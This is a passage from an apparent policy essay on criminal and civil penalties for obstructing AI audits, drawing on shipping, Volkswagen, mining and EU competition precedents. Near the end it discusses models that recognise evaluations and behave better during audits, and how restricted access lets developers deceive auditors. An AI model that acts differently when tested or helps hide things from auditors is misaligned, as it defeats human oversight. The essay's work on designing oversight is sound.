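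The bill that followed the draft is unlikely to become law. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely passes. Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the government would not support the bill but was considering narrower measures.

### Fine caps and a developer's revenue

The ratio between two fines matters little if both are small relative to the developer's revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $184 million a day. At that rate, California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals less than eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million fine for a later violation equals about 23 minutes. The FRONTIER Act's $90 million for keeping an auditor out for 90 days equals about half a day's revenue.

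The EU's 3% cap is far higher. It applies to turnover in the financial year before the fine, so it rises as a company grows, but with a year's delay. The cap on a fine in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026. Financial Express puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, and 3% of that alone is almost $1 billion. Revenue had grown by about 1,200% from the same period of 2025, which implies about $2.6 billion then, and 3% of that is only $77 million.

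Suppose a hidden training run produced a model that earned 5% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or about $850 million. A $1 billion fine would deter this only if the chance of paying it were at least 85%. Revenue overstates the gain, because the company also pays for chips and staff. But a developer in a race for customers may value an early release at more than the profit it brings in that quarter.

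### Prison and the right to operate

A company can sometimes repay a manager's fine or hide its own fine among its other costs, but the manager who made the decision must serve any prison sentence personally. How long that sentence should be is less clear. *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* (Tabbach, 2010) argues that where prison is the only sanction, the term should be as long as possible, even when offenders can take steps to avoid it, but this conclusion leaves out proportionality.

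A company that loses the right to sell its model loses the revenue that made the violation attractive, so this penalty grows with the gain. If a model brings in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, suspending it for 15 days would cost the company about $276 million, enough to meet the $275 million target in the worked example. A Senate bill, S. 2938, comes close to a licence system. The text reproduced on congress.wiki would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without giving the government the required information. It also sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day rather than a maximum.

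The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can also suspend a model, but as a safety measure rather than a punishment. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a final order expires after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce again finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and it must end once the risk has passed. Company A could not lose a safe model under this power just for lying about it.

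The model gives a reason to attach the loss of a licence to concealment first. If the authority withdrew a licence for every serious violation, S and the reward for hiding violations would both become very large. If it did so only for deliberate deception, a developer that had committed a violation could keep its licence by confessing. But the threat has to be believable. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces may depend on the developer's AI model, and an official may prefer a fine to cutting them off.

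### Certainty and severity in practice

Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime and punishment, concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. In one study he discusses, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok examined California's three-strikes law, which imposed at least 25 years in prison for a third felony. They compared offenders who had two qualifying convictions with others who had been tried for two qualifying crimes but convicted of only one. Arrests were about 20% lower in the first group, a modest effect for such a large increase in punishment. In Florida, David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending hardly fell when young offenders turned 18 and much harsher adult sentences began to apply.

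Most of this evidence is about street crime. Executives have more time to calculate and more to lose, so severity may affect them more. *What Works?* (2016), a systematic review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, pooled 58 studies of corporate crime. Results varied for single measures (laws, punitive sanctions, non-punitive action by regulators, and regulatory policies such as inspections), but combinations of them significantly reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The review therefore gives little support to a statute that relies on one very large fine.

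Later research also suggests that companies respond to visible enforcement. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied the American workplace safety agency's press releases about large fines. It compared cases just above and just below the cut-off for publicity and found that a single press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Injuries also fell, so companies were not just hiding violations better.

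More inspections do not always help. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories, and compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits were random and found fewer of the extreme polluters whom the regulator usually punished. Factories responded to the prospect of a penalty, not to the visit itself. An auditor who finds a missing training run at Company A but can do nothing about it therefore adds little to p.

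Companies also behave better while someone is measuring. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to study American areas where air monitors ran only one day in six, on a published schedule. Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. A frontier developer that knows the date of an audit could similarly improve its behaviour just for the audit, and a regulator that looked only at the results would overestimate how well its rules were working.

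None of these studies measures whether heavier penalties stop companies from destroying evidence, and researchers cannot easily observe successful concealment. The evidence on AI is little more than guesswork. Scher informally estimates that criminalising frontier research under an international agreement would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The estimate also concerns research that is itself illegal, whereas Company A could lawfully have trained its model and reported it.

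### Starting with mild penalties

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should begin with persuasion and turn to punishment only when persuasion fails. They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with advice at the bottom, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, and finally suspension or loss of the licence. Most cases should end near the bottom, where companies cooperate partly because they know the regulator can escalate.

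The model gives this approach a good deal of support. If the penalty for a first violation is $20 million rather than $100 million, leaving the violation in the open costs the company $12 million on average. With q at 0.2, k at $5 million and a concealment penalty of $100 million, hiding it costs $25 million on average, so the company does better not to hide it. Civil enforcement also helps because its lower standard of proof raises q. If it raised q from 0.2 to 0.4, the concealment penalty needed for a violation that carries a $100 million penalty would halve to $137.5 million. Leniency for companies that report themselves also lowers the concealment penalty needed.

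In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of treating first violations lightly and repeat offenders severely. They estimated that ending the escalation while keeping total fines constant would raise the damage from pollution by 164%.

Critics can reply that the pyramid depends on repeated violations that the regulator can see. A factory that pollutes every month gives an inspector many chances to escalate, but Company A may hide one important training run in three years, and the authority may never learn of it. With a mild first response, the expected cost of hiding a run is $12 million, so hiding any run worth more than that is still profitable. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the authority may not get a second chance. Escalation also needs a credible top level, which a civil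 penalty of $1 million does not provide against a company earning $184 million a day.

This reply is persuasive for deliberate deception but not for ordinary breaches. When a developer files its compute figure late or miscalculates it, an authority can start with a warning, because a heavy fine would mainly encourage developers to hide their mistakes. That reason for leniency does not apply to a company that wipes its logs after learning of an audit. The company has already shown that it will not cooperate, and it has destroyed the information the authority would need to tell whether a warning had worked.

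## What happened when other industries punished obstruction?

Shipping companies, a carmaker, a coal company and suspected cartels have falsified records, cheated on tests or destroyed evidence when inspectors came, much as Company A did. Authorities have punished such conduct for decades, often without proving the harm behind it. There is much less evidence that these punishments deterred anyone else.

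### False record books at sea

Oil and water collect in the bilge, the bottom of a ship's hull. Under MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, a ship may pump this mixture overboard only after removing nearly all the oil, and the crew must log each discharge in an oil record book. Treating the waste or paying a port to take it costs money, and illegal dumping in the middle of an ocean is hard to detect.

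The United States generally cannot prosecute a foreign ship for what it dumps on the high seas. In a case about the Trident Navigator, the Fifth Circuit (2016), a federal appeals court for Texas and nearby states, explained that dumping dirty bilge water in international waters violated international law but could not be prosecuted under the American statute. Prosecutors therefore file charges for bringing a false record book into an American port.

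The leading case is the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Kun Yun Jho* (2008). Jho was chief engineer of the Pacific Ruby, a tanker flying the Marshall Islands flag. Another engineer told the Coast Guard that the ship was discharging oil illegally and that Jho had tampered with the equipment meant to detect it. Inspectors boarded the ship, talked to Jho about the record book and found nothing wrong. They found evidence of the discharges only on a later visit.

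A trial judge dismissed the record-book charges because the crew had made the false entries outside American waters. The appeals court reversed. The regulations require a ship to "maintain" its record book, and the court read this as a duty not to enter port with a book known to be inaccurate. Otherwise, a crew could escape the rule by falsifying the whole book just before arriving. Four other federal appeals courts take the same view, including the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Korotkiy* (2024).

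The same reasoning would help an AI authority. If Company A did its second run in a country with no compute rules, the American government might have no power over the training, but it could still punish the company for filing a false account of it in the United States. In *Jho*, prosecutors brought eight charges, one for each time the ship entered port with the false book, and the appeals court left the trial judge to decide how many offences that made. An AI statute should specify whether a company that repeats a false figure in four quarterly reports has committed one offence or four.

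The U.S. Code's *Penalties for violations* makes a knowing violation a felony. The government can also refuse to let the ship leave port until the owner posts a bond, so a foreign company cannot avoid the fine by sailing away. The court may pay up to half the fine to whoever provided the information that led to the conviction.

The largest case concerned Princess Cruise Lines, part of the Carnival group. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered To Pay $40 Million For Illegal Dumping*, the company's ship Caribbean Princess had been illegally discharging waste since 2005. In August 2013 a newly hired engineer photographed a "magic pipe" that bypassed the treatment equipment. While oily waste went into the sea off England, the crew ran clean seawater through the monitor to create a false digital record. Senior engineers then removed the pipe and told the crew to lie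 to inspectors. The chief engineer staged a fake inquiry in the control room and held up a sign warning colleagues that head office might be listening to the recording.

Princess pleaded guilty to seven felonies and received a $40 million penalty in 2017. The judge awarded $1 million to the engineer and put the company on probation for five years, with outside audits of Carnival's ships and a court-appointed monitor.

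Carnival then interfered with the audits. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty* describes how the company secretly sent teams to prepare ships before the auditors arrived. The judge ordered it to stop in December 2017, but it soon started a second secret programme. Staff on two ships also falsified training records. In 2019 the company paid another $20 million. It paid $1 million more in 2022 because it had not set up an independent office for internal investigations, and managers had delayed and influenced draft reports, according to the department's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation*.

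The first penalty was probably too small to change much by itself. Carnival's revenue in 2017 was about $17.5 billion, so $40 million was less than a day's revenue. The audits did more, because they let the court monitor the company regularly and exposed the later violations. The judge also made the chairman and the chief executive attend hearings in person.

#### Paying the informant

Few of these cases would exist without whistleblowers. Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) reports a law firm's review of 100 prosecutions from 1993 to 2017. The courts imposed more than $270 million in sanctions and awarded more than $33 million to 206 whistleblowers, an average of about $160,000 each. The firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the result, but the Justice Department also says that more than half of such prosecutions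 begin with a whistleblower.

Awards can be much larger. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Overseas Shipholding Group, which owned Jho's ship, paid $37 million in 2007 for deliberate pollution by its fleet, and that a dozen crew members received $437,500 each. One of them had kept a journal hidden inside another book.

Critics say the awards encourage crew members to wait. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) describes crew members who gathered evidence for months instead of telling their employer, so that they could collect an award when the ship reached the United States. The dumping continued while they waited. A delay would matter more if the secret were a dangerous AI model. An AI law could reduce the award for an insider who kept quiet without good reason, but too large a reduction might lead someone who had already waited a month to say nothing at all.

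#### Did the dumping stop?

The best evidence on deterrence at sea comes from Europe. *Temporal displacement of environmental crime* (2017) used records of surveillance flights over the Dutch part of the North Sea from 1992 to 2011. Radar could detect a slick at night, but the observer on the plane could not confirm by eye that it was oil, so a defendant could contest the evidence in court. Illegal discharges jumped just after sunset. Because the time of sunset changes through the year, the study could separate the effect of darkness from ships' daily routines. An earlier version of the paper reports that discharges had already fallen considerably, so the number that moved to the night was fairly small.

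Ships' crews therefore responded to the chance of conviction even though the punishments were mild. The study does not test the American record-book prosecutions, from which some companies have clearly not learned. The German operator MST committed new offences while on probation for earlier ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *German Shipping Operator Sentenced to Pay $3.2 Million for Obstruction of Justice*. In August 2026 a Pennsylvania court fined two companies a total of $1.75 million over the container ship MSC Samira III. The Ritz Herald's *Shipping Firms Fined $1.75 Million for Concealing Oily Waste Discharges* reports that the crew had shown the Coast Guard a false record book twice in January 2025, almost 17 years after *Jho*.

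### Volkswagen's test software

Carmakers selling in the United States must certify that their vehicles meet pollution limits. Regulators check this in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed, public sequence of speeds.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers realised that they could not build a diesel engine that met new American limits and would sell well. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they instead wrote software that recognised the published test sequence and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the software turned the controls down and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers later added a check on the steering wheel angle to help the software recognise a test. They installed this update in cars already on the road and told regulators that it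 would improve durability and emissions.

Volkswagen's deception failed because researchers at West Virginia University tested its cars on the road. The results, published in 2014, did not match the laboratory emissions figures. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen's staff answered regulators' questions with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. The company admitted the truth in September 2015. As it prepared to do so, employees deleted thousands of documents after an in-house lawyer hinted that an order to preserve them was coming.

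Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars by means of false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, and accepted an outside monitor for three years. Prosecutors did not have to show that the extra pollution had made any particular person ill. They also needed the deception to bring criminal charges, because the Clean Air Act provided only civil penalties for selling a car with cheating software, while lying to the regulator about it was a crime.

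Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the United States over the company's cheating on emissions tests. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the cheating software and later cooperated with prosecutors, received 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan and misled regulators there, received seven years. Federal agents arrested Schmidt in Miami during a visit. The five people indicted with him in 2017 were believed to be in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

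German prosecutors took much longer. A court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers in May 2025, after a trial of almost four years. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reports that the former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. One of them was the most senior defendant, who had sat on the Volkswagen brand's development board. In March 2026 cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reported that the four had appealed and saw themselves as scapegoats.

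The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned in 2015 and denies criminal responsibility. A court has provisionally ended the case against him because he is too ill to stand trial. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million. Germany's highest criminal court upheld the sentence in December 2025, as the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Rupert Stadler* (2025) reported.

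The choice of offence partly explains the difference in speed. German prosecutors charged fraud against car buyers, so the court had to consider what millions of customers had lost. It put the damage at €2.1 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The American case against the company was mainly about what it had told regulators and what it had hidden from them. But Volkswagen, Liang and Schmidt pleaded guilty, so the American prosecutors didn't need a trial, and the comparison therefore overstates the advantage of charging deception of regulators.

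The scandal has cost Volkswagen about €33 billion, far more than the American criminal penalty. The scandal did not immediately end cheating in the industry. Hino, a Japanese maker of truck engines, admitted in 2025 that its staff had submitted altered emissions data to American regulators until 2019, four years after Volkswagen's confession. From 2017 the European Union required new types of car to pass emissions tests on the road as well as in the laboratory, which made software that recognises a laboratory much less useful.

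### Warnings at Upper Big Branch

Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Managers at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia similarly used advance warnings to prepare for inspections. Federal inspectors must visit an underground mine at least four times a year, and the law forbids anyone to give advance notice of a visit. When an inspector reached the gate, a guard radioed the mine office, which phoned the crews underground. The crews then had time to improve the ventilation or cover coal dust with crushed rock, which stops it from exploding, before the inspector reached them.

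On 5 April 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 miners. The federal mine safety agency concluded that a small methane ignition had set off coal dust that the company had allowed to build up. The agency found that advance warnings of inspections had helped hide the danger, and that managers kept two sets of books and recorded some hazards only in the set that inspectors did not see.

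Hughie Stover, the head of security at the mine, told federal investigators that the company did not warn crews of inspections. Witnesses testified that he had told the guards to give such warnings. In January 2011, during the criminal investigation, he ordered a subordinate to throw away thousands of pages of security records. A jury convicted him of making a false statement and of trying to destroy the documents, and he received three years in prison. The charges were brought under sections 1001 and 1519, the general federal laws that would apply to Company A. Gary May, a superintendent, admitted conspiring to obstruct the safety agency, partly by giving warnings and falsifying records, and received 21 months.

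Prosecutors accused Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, of conspiring to break safety rules and to obstruct the safety agency, and of lying to investors about the company's safety record. In December 2015 the jury convicted him only of conspiring to wilfully violate safety standards, a misdemeanour. The judge imposed the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

Stover, who lied about the warnings, received three times the prison sentence of Blankenship, who ran the company. This was partly because the jury could compare Stover's statement with what the guards remembered, whereas the case against Blankenship depended on what he knew and intended when he pressed managers to produce more coal. The rest of the difference came from the maximum sentences Congress had set, which were one year for a wilful safety violation and 20 years for destroying records. Warning others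 of an inspector's visit carried only six months.

At Company A, the engineer who runs the deletion script is like the security chief, and the executive who wants the model released on time is like Blankenship. An oversight offence will tend to catch the engineer, because a physical act or a lie is easier to prove than pressure from above. If the law punished only concealment, the executive would have little to fear unless the prosecutor could show that he ordered it or knew of it.

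Nobody has isolated the effect of these convictions on other mines. Deaths in American coal mines fell from 48 in 2010 to 8 in 2016, but the industry was shrinking and the agency had also changed how it inspected mines. Inspectors began arriving at unusual hours and taking control of mine phones so that nobody could call underground. They still found mines that warned workers of inspections. A bill in Congress would have made advance notice of an inspection a felony, but it did not pass.

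### Seals and deleted messages

The European Commission inspects the offices of suspected cartel members without warning. Its inspectors may copy records, question staff and seal rooms overnight. Under the EU's main competition regulation, which took effect in 2004, a company that intentionally or negligently refuses an inspection, gives incomplete records or breaks a seal faces a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission does not have to prove that the company belonged to a cartel.

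In May 2006 European Commission inspectors locked documents in a room at the Munich offices of E.ON Energie, a German energy company, and put an adhesive seal across the door. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels such a seal off. E.ON suggested that vibrations, humidity or a cleaner's strong cleaning product might have caused this, and pointed out that the seal was past its recommended shelf life. The Commission rejected these explanations and fined the company €38 million in 2008.

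The EU's courts upheld the fine in 2010 and 2012. The Commission did not have to show that anyone had entered the room or taken a document, because once the seal was broken, nobody could be sure that the evidence was complete. The same argument applies to Company A's wiped logs.

In a more recent and even closer case, during an inspection in March 2023, a senior employee at International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American maker of scents and flavours, deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor, despite knowing about the inspection. In June 2024 the European Commission fined the company €15.9 million. The fine would have been 0.3% of turnover, but the Commission halved it because IFF cooperated. In September 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield, a French maker of artificial turf, and its former parent company €172,000 for an incomplete answer to a request for information.

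These fines are well below the limit of 1% of turnover, which is itself low compared with the 10% limit for cartels. If the Commission has a 60% chance of proving a cartel from intact records, a company facing the maximum fine for each violation would expect to pay less by destroying the records, even if the Commission were certain to prove the destruction. The EU AI Act avoids this gap for the largest models by setting the same limit for obstruction and for the violation it could hide.

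The Commission can narrow the gap in competition cases by raising the cartel fine of a company that obstructs the investigation. In 2007 it added 30% to Sony's fine for fixing the price of professional videotapes because one employee had refused to answer questions and another had shredded documents during the inspection. The increase is larger when the cartel is more serious, but the Commission can impose it only if enough evidence survives to prove the cartel.

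The Commission has issued only a handful of these fines in more than 20 years, so it is hard to tell whether they deter anyone. The small number may mean that most companies obey, or that most employees who delete messages are not caught.

### Treating refusal as a violation

Some laws close this gap by punishing a refusal to be tested the same way as the violation the test might have revealed. The most common example is the breath test. In Britain, a driver who fails to provide a specimen for analysis without a reasonable excuse faces up to six months in prison and normally a driving ban of at least a year, the same as for driving with too much alcohol. Drivers can be excused if a medical condition prevents them from blowing hard enough, but not because they believe the test is unnecessary.

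British law goes further when someone has died. Causing death by careless driving while over the alcohol limit carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and a careless driver who kills someone and then refuses to give a specimen commits the same offence. The prosecutor must still prove the careless driving and the death, but the refusal replaces proof that the driver had been drinking. Without that rule, a drunk driver who had killed someone would have a strong reason to refuse.

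American states vary more. Many suspend the licence of a driver who refuses, and some also make refusal a crime. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish a driver under arrest for refusing a breath test, but not for refusing a warrantless blood test, because taking blood is more intrusive. The federal road safety agency estimated that about a quarter of drivers asked to take a test in 2011 refused. Where refusing carries a lighter penalty than failing, a drunk driver who knows the rules may sensibly refuse.

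In sport, the World Anti-Doping Code normally imposes a four-year ban on an athlete who deliberately refuses or evades a test, the same as for deliberately using a serious banned substance. Athletes must also tell the authorities where to find them, and three failures in a year count as a violation even if nobody suspects them of taking anything.

In September 2018, drug-testing officials came to the home of Sun Yang, a Chinese Olympic swimming champion. He gave blood but then objected that some of them lacked proper papers, and a security guard broke the container of one blood sample with a hammer. A panel of the international swimming federation cleared him because it accepted that the officials' papers were inadequate. The Court of Arbitration for Sport disagreed, holding that an athlete who doubts the officials' authority should normally let them keep the sample and object afterwards,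 because nobody can recover a destroyed sample. It banned him for eight years because this was his second violation. A Swiss court set that decision aside because of one arbitrator's social media posts, and a new panel reduced the ban to four years and three months.

Since 2012, American law has treated a medicine as "adulterated", and therefore illegal to sell, if its manufacturer delays, denies or limits a factory inspection or refuses to let inspectors in. This applies even if the medicine itself is pure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the rule in 2013 against Wockhardt, an Indian manufacturer, after staff at one of its factories tried to hide records from an inspector, who found torn-up manufacturing records in the waste. The agency also blocked imports from the factory.

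The FDA can stop a company's imports without waiting for a conviction, and the company loses sales until it lets inspectors in and satisfies them. A fine for turning inspectors away, by contrast, is a single cost that the company can weigh against the value of its secret. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017, which suggests that it was satisfied with the approach, although no good study measures how many refusals the rule has prevented.

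The deterrence model explains why such rules work against open refusal. Everyone can see a refusal, so the chance of proving it is close to 100%. Suppose the underlying violation carries a $100 million penalty and the authority would prove it 60% of the time. A company that allows the inspection loses $60 million on average. If refusal carries the same penalty, a company that refuses loses about $100 million. Equal penalties deter secret deletion much less because it is harder to prove.

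If Company A turned auditors away, the law could ban it from selling the model until the audit took place, and reserve the heavier penalty for secretly wiping logs.

### What carries over to AI

The rule against false record books is the easiest to apply to AI. A ship's record book and a developer's training log both describe events that the inspector did not see, and either can be false even if those events caused no damage. As in *Jho*, a government can punish the false record without first agreeing with other governments about what happened abroad.

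Auditors can also check a developer's reported compute against electricity bills, chip purchases and a cloud supplier's records, much as the researchers who caught Volkswagen compared its cars' emissions in the laboratory with those on the road. But anyone could rent a Volkswagen and put measuring equipment in the boot, whereas outsiders cannot borrow an unreleased model, and the developer controls most of the evidence about it. Auditors therefore need a legal right to the kind of access that the researchers could get by renting a car.

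Insiders are likely to matter as much in AI cases as they do at sea. A large training run needs engineers, much as a bypass pipe needs a crew, and any of them may keep a copy of an invoice or a message. But a financial award may be less persuasive to AI engineers. An award of $160,000 can be several years' pay for a sailor from the Philippines, while an engineer at a frontier developer may own shares worth millions that would lose value in a scandal. An award of half of California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $500,000. A tenth of a $1 billion European fine would be $100 million, but the EU AI Act offers no such award.

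The precedents from shipping and cars apply poorly to tests of what an AI model can do. Regulators specify how much oil may remain in the water a ship discharges and how many grams of pollution a car may emit per mile, and two competent laboratories should get similar results. Experts still disagree about how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the result may depend on the wording of the questions, the tools the model can use and how long the testers try. If a company reports that its model failed such a test and an auditor later gets it to succeed, the company's report may still have been honest.

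Prosecutions for misreporting a model's safety would therefore often turn into disputes between experts. It is safer to criminalise lies about the tests, such as how many the company ran, which version of the model it tested and what the model answered. A jury can understand the lie if a developer runs 50 tests, finds that the model gave dangerous help in 10 and reports the other 40 as the full set.

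*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) reported that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use, so a model may behave better during an audit, as Volkswagen's cars did. The similarity is misleading because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat, whereas an AI developer may have neither intended nor noticed the change in its model's behaviour. The developer deceives the auditors only if its staff trained the model to do this, or knew about it and hid it. If they did neither, Europe's change to road tests is the better precedent, since auditors can make tests more like ordinary use without accusing anyone of a crime.

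The rule that a refusal counts as a violation suits AI in one respect, because developers, like drug companies, need customers. Like the loss of a licence, though, the rule is harder to enforce if customers depend on the developer. The FDA can usually block one factory because other companies make similar medicines, but it has still sometimes exempted drugs in short supply. For an AI model, a ban on new releases that left existing services running would be easier to enforce.

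The principle from Sun Yang's case, comply first and object later, also needs some adjustment for AI audits. A blood sample is of little use to a rival athlete, but a copy of a model's weights could be worth billions of dollars to a rival developer or a foreign government. Company A could reasonably object if auditors demanded to take a copy away. One compromise, based on the Commission's seals, would be for the company to keep the weights and logs on its own premises, sealed and unaltered, until a court decides whether the auditors may see them. The company could then object without destroying anything, and if it broke the seal, the authority could punish that without knowing what was behind it.

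## How should obstructing an audit be defined as an offence?

An audit offence should treat deception and open refusal differently. Nobody has a good reason to knowingly lie to an auditor or destroy a record to keep it from them, so the offence can be complete as soon as the person does either. A developer that openly refuses a demand may have a good reason, so refusal should become a crime only after a public authority has backed the demand and a court has had the chance to review it.

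### Which auditors the law should protect

Company A's examiners could be state inspectors, government-licensed verifiers, or auditors the company hires. In the United States, lying to a federal inspector is probably already a crime. But the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private firms. The developer would choose and pay its annual auditor, though neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result.

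The U.S. House of Representatives bill does not expressly forbid lying to these auditors. Its penalties for false statements cover only certain documents, so they would not apply to a manager who misleads the annual auditor in an interview. The lie might never reach the government, because the auditor reports to the developer, which sends the government a redacted copy of the report.

If the offence covers every audit that a law requires or an authority orders, it protects Company A's annual auditor even though the company pays for the audit. An offence that protected only public officials would leave out most of the audits the bill creates.

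British company law has protected financial auditors in this way for decades. Section 499 of the *Companies Act 2006* gives an auditor access to a company's books at all times and the right to demand explanations from the company's staff, anyone who holds its books, its British subsidiaries, and people who held these positions at the relevant time. Section 501 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give the auditor a materially misleading, false or deceptive statement. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and the prosecutor does not have to show that any investor lost money. Failing to answer without delay is a separate offence unless answering was not reasonably practicable, and it is punishable only by a fine.

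The British text has a serious gap because it does not make a company liable for misleading its own auditor. Olympus, a Japanese camera maker, hid losses in its accounts for 13 years, and the $1.7 billion fraud came to light in 2011. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged Olympus and its British subsidiary, Gyrus, with misleading Gyrus's auditor. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Business crime* (2016) explains that the two companies admitted the facts but argued that section 501 did not apply to them. The courts agreed, because the section refers back to the people whom the auditor can question under section 499, and that list omits the company under audit. The judge noted that where Parliament wanted to make a company liable, it said so. The SFO's *Gyrus Group Ltd and Olympus Corporation* (2015) records that it dropped the case in November 2015. The SFO could not prosecute the individuals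 because Japan does not extradite its nationals.

An AI law should therefore name the developer as a possible offender. Copying the equivalent section of the Irish Statute Book's *Companies Act 2014* (2014) would not be enough, because that section applies to "an officer of a company", and the definition of this term includes every employee but does not mention the company itself.

The British offence has also been little used. *Tougher action must be taken against those who mislead auditors*, a 2021 opinion piece published by the accountants' institute ICAEW, criticises the absence of successful cases and attributes it to the low maximum sentence and the vague letters in which directors assure auditors that the accounts are sound. The vagueness is easier to fix. A jury will struggle to decide whether Company A "has disclosed all relevant information", but can easily decide whether a signed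 list of every training run for a particular model is complete.

The American rule on financial audits covers more people and more conduct. Congress directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to write it in section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) explains that the rule bars a company's officers and directors from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing its auditor, even if they fail. The rule also binds anyone acting under their direction, such as a supplier who sends the auditor a false confirmation. A similar AI rule would cover a cloud provider that altered its usage records at Company A's request.

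Congress had described the wrong as acting "for the purpose of" making the accounts misleading. The SEC instead wrote "knew or should have known", which is a negligence standard. Its example was an officer who blocks an audit procedure to hide his own embezzlement. He may not care whether investors receive false accounts, but he should know that they might. Likewise, a manager at Company A might wipe logs to hide the fact that he has been mining cryptocurrency on the company's chips. He isn't trying to hide a dangerous model, but the auditors lose the same evidence. An AI offence should therefore require proof that he meant to keep the logs from the auditors, whatever his reason.

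Negligence is enough for liability only when the SEC brings a civil case. Federal prosecutors charged the chief financial officer of Network Associates, a software company, with seven counts of lying to auditors. A jury convicted him, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the conviction in *USA v. Prabhat Goyal* (2010). The law firm Simpson Thacher's *In Vacating the Conviction of Network Associates' Former CFO, the Ninth Circuit* (2010) explains that prosecutors must prove wilful and knowing deception, and that it is not enough to show an executive understood the accounting rules and wanted good results. An AI law could make the same distinction, with civil penalties for careless answers and prosecution for deliberate lies.

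### What the developer must hand over

Refusing an auditor access is unlawful only if the law defines what access the developer owes. The FRONTIER Act would entitle auditors to the materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes in redacted form. The developer could set security rules for the annual auditor, such as requiring the auditor to work on the developer's premises or forbidding notes and copies. Its rules for licensed verifiers would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and a verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

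The looser wording for the annual auditor leaves room for obstruction. Company A could put auditors in a locked room with 50,000 pages of logs, forbid them to take notes, and argue that it had complied. The narrow tailoring requirement should apply to both types of auditor.

The right list of what developers must provide depends on the audit, although a legislature might prefer a fixed list. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to do an auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model each network could access, how many queries it could make, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power.

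When the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and larger networks helped most, and seeing the model's internal calculations added little. But when the task was to detect a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another, networks that saw only the final answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Networks did better as they saw more of the model's internal calculations.

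A third test measured how well a network could detect lies in a language model's replies. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means separating lies from honest replies perfectly. The network averaged 0.90 when trained on 3,000 replies without access to the model's internals, and 0.92 when trained on 100 replies with access to one internal layer. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on types of lies the network had not trained on.

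The first two tests used small models built for the experiment, and the third used a standard collection of lies, so a legislature should not copy the numbers into a statute. But the results support a duty to provide what each audit reasonably needs. They also show how a developer could use restricted access to deceive auditors, who may be unable to tell from final answers alone that the answers came from somewhere else.

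Brundage and colleagues would give every auditor at least generous access to query the model. More thorough audits might also need the weights, the ability to modify the model, or a version without safeguards, to show what could happen if they failed. Auditors would also need enough computing power and a secure place to run tests where the company could not watch or influence them.

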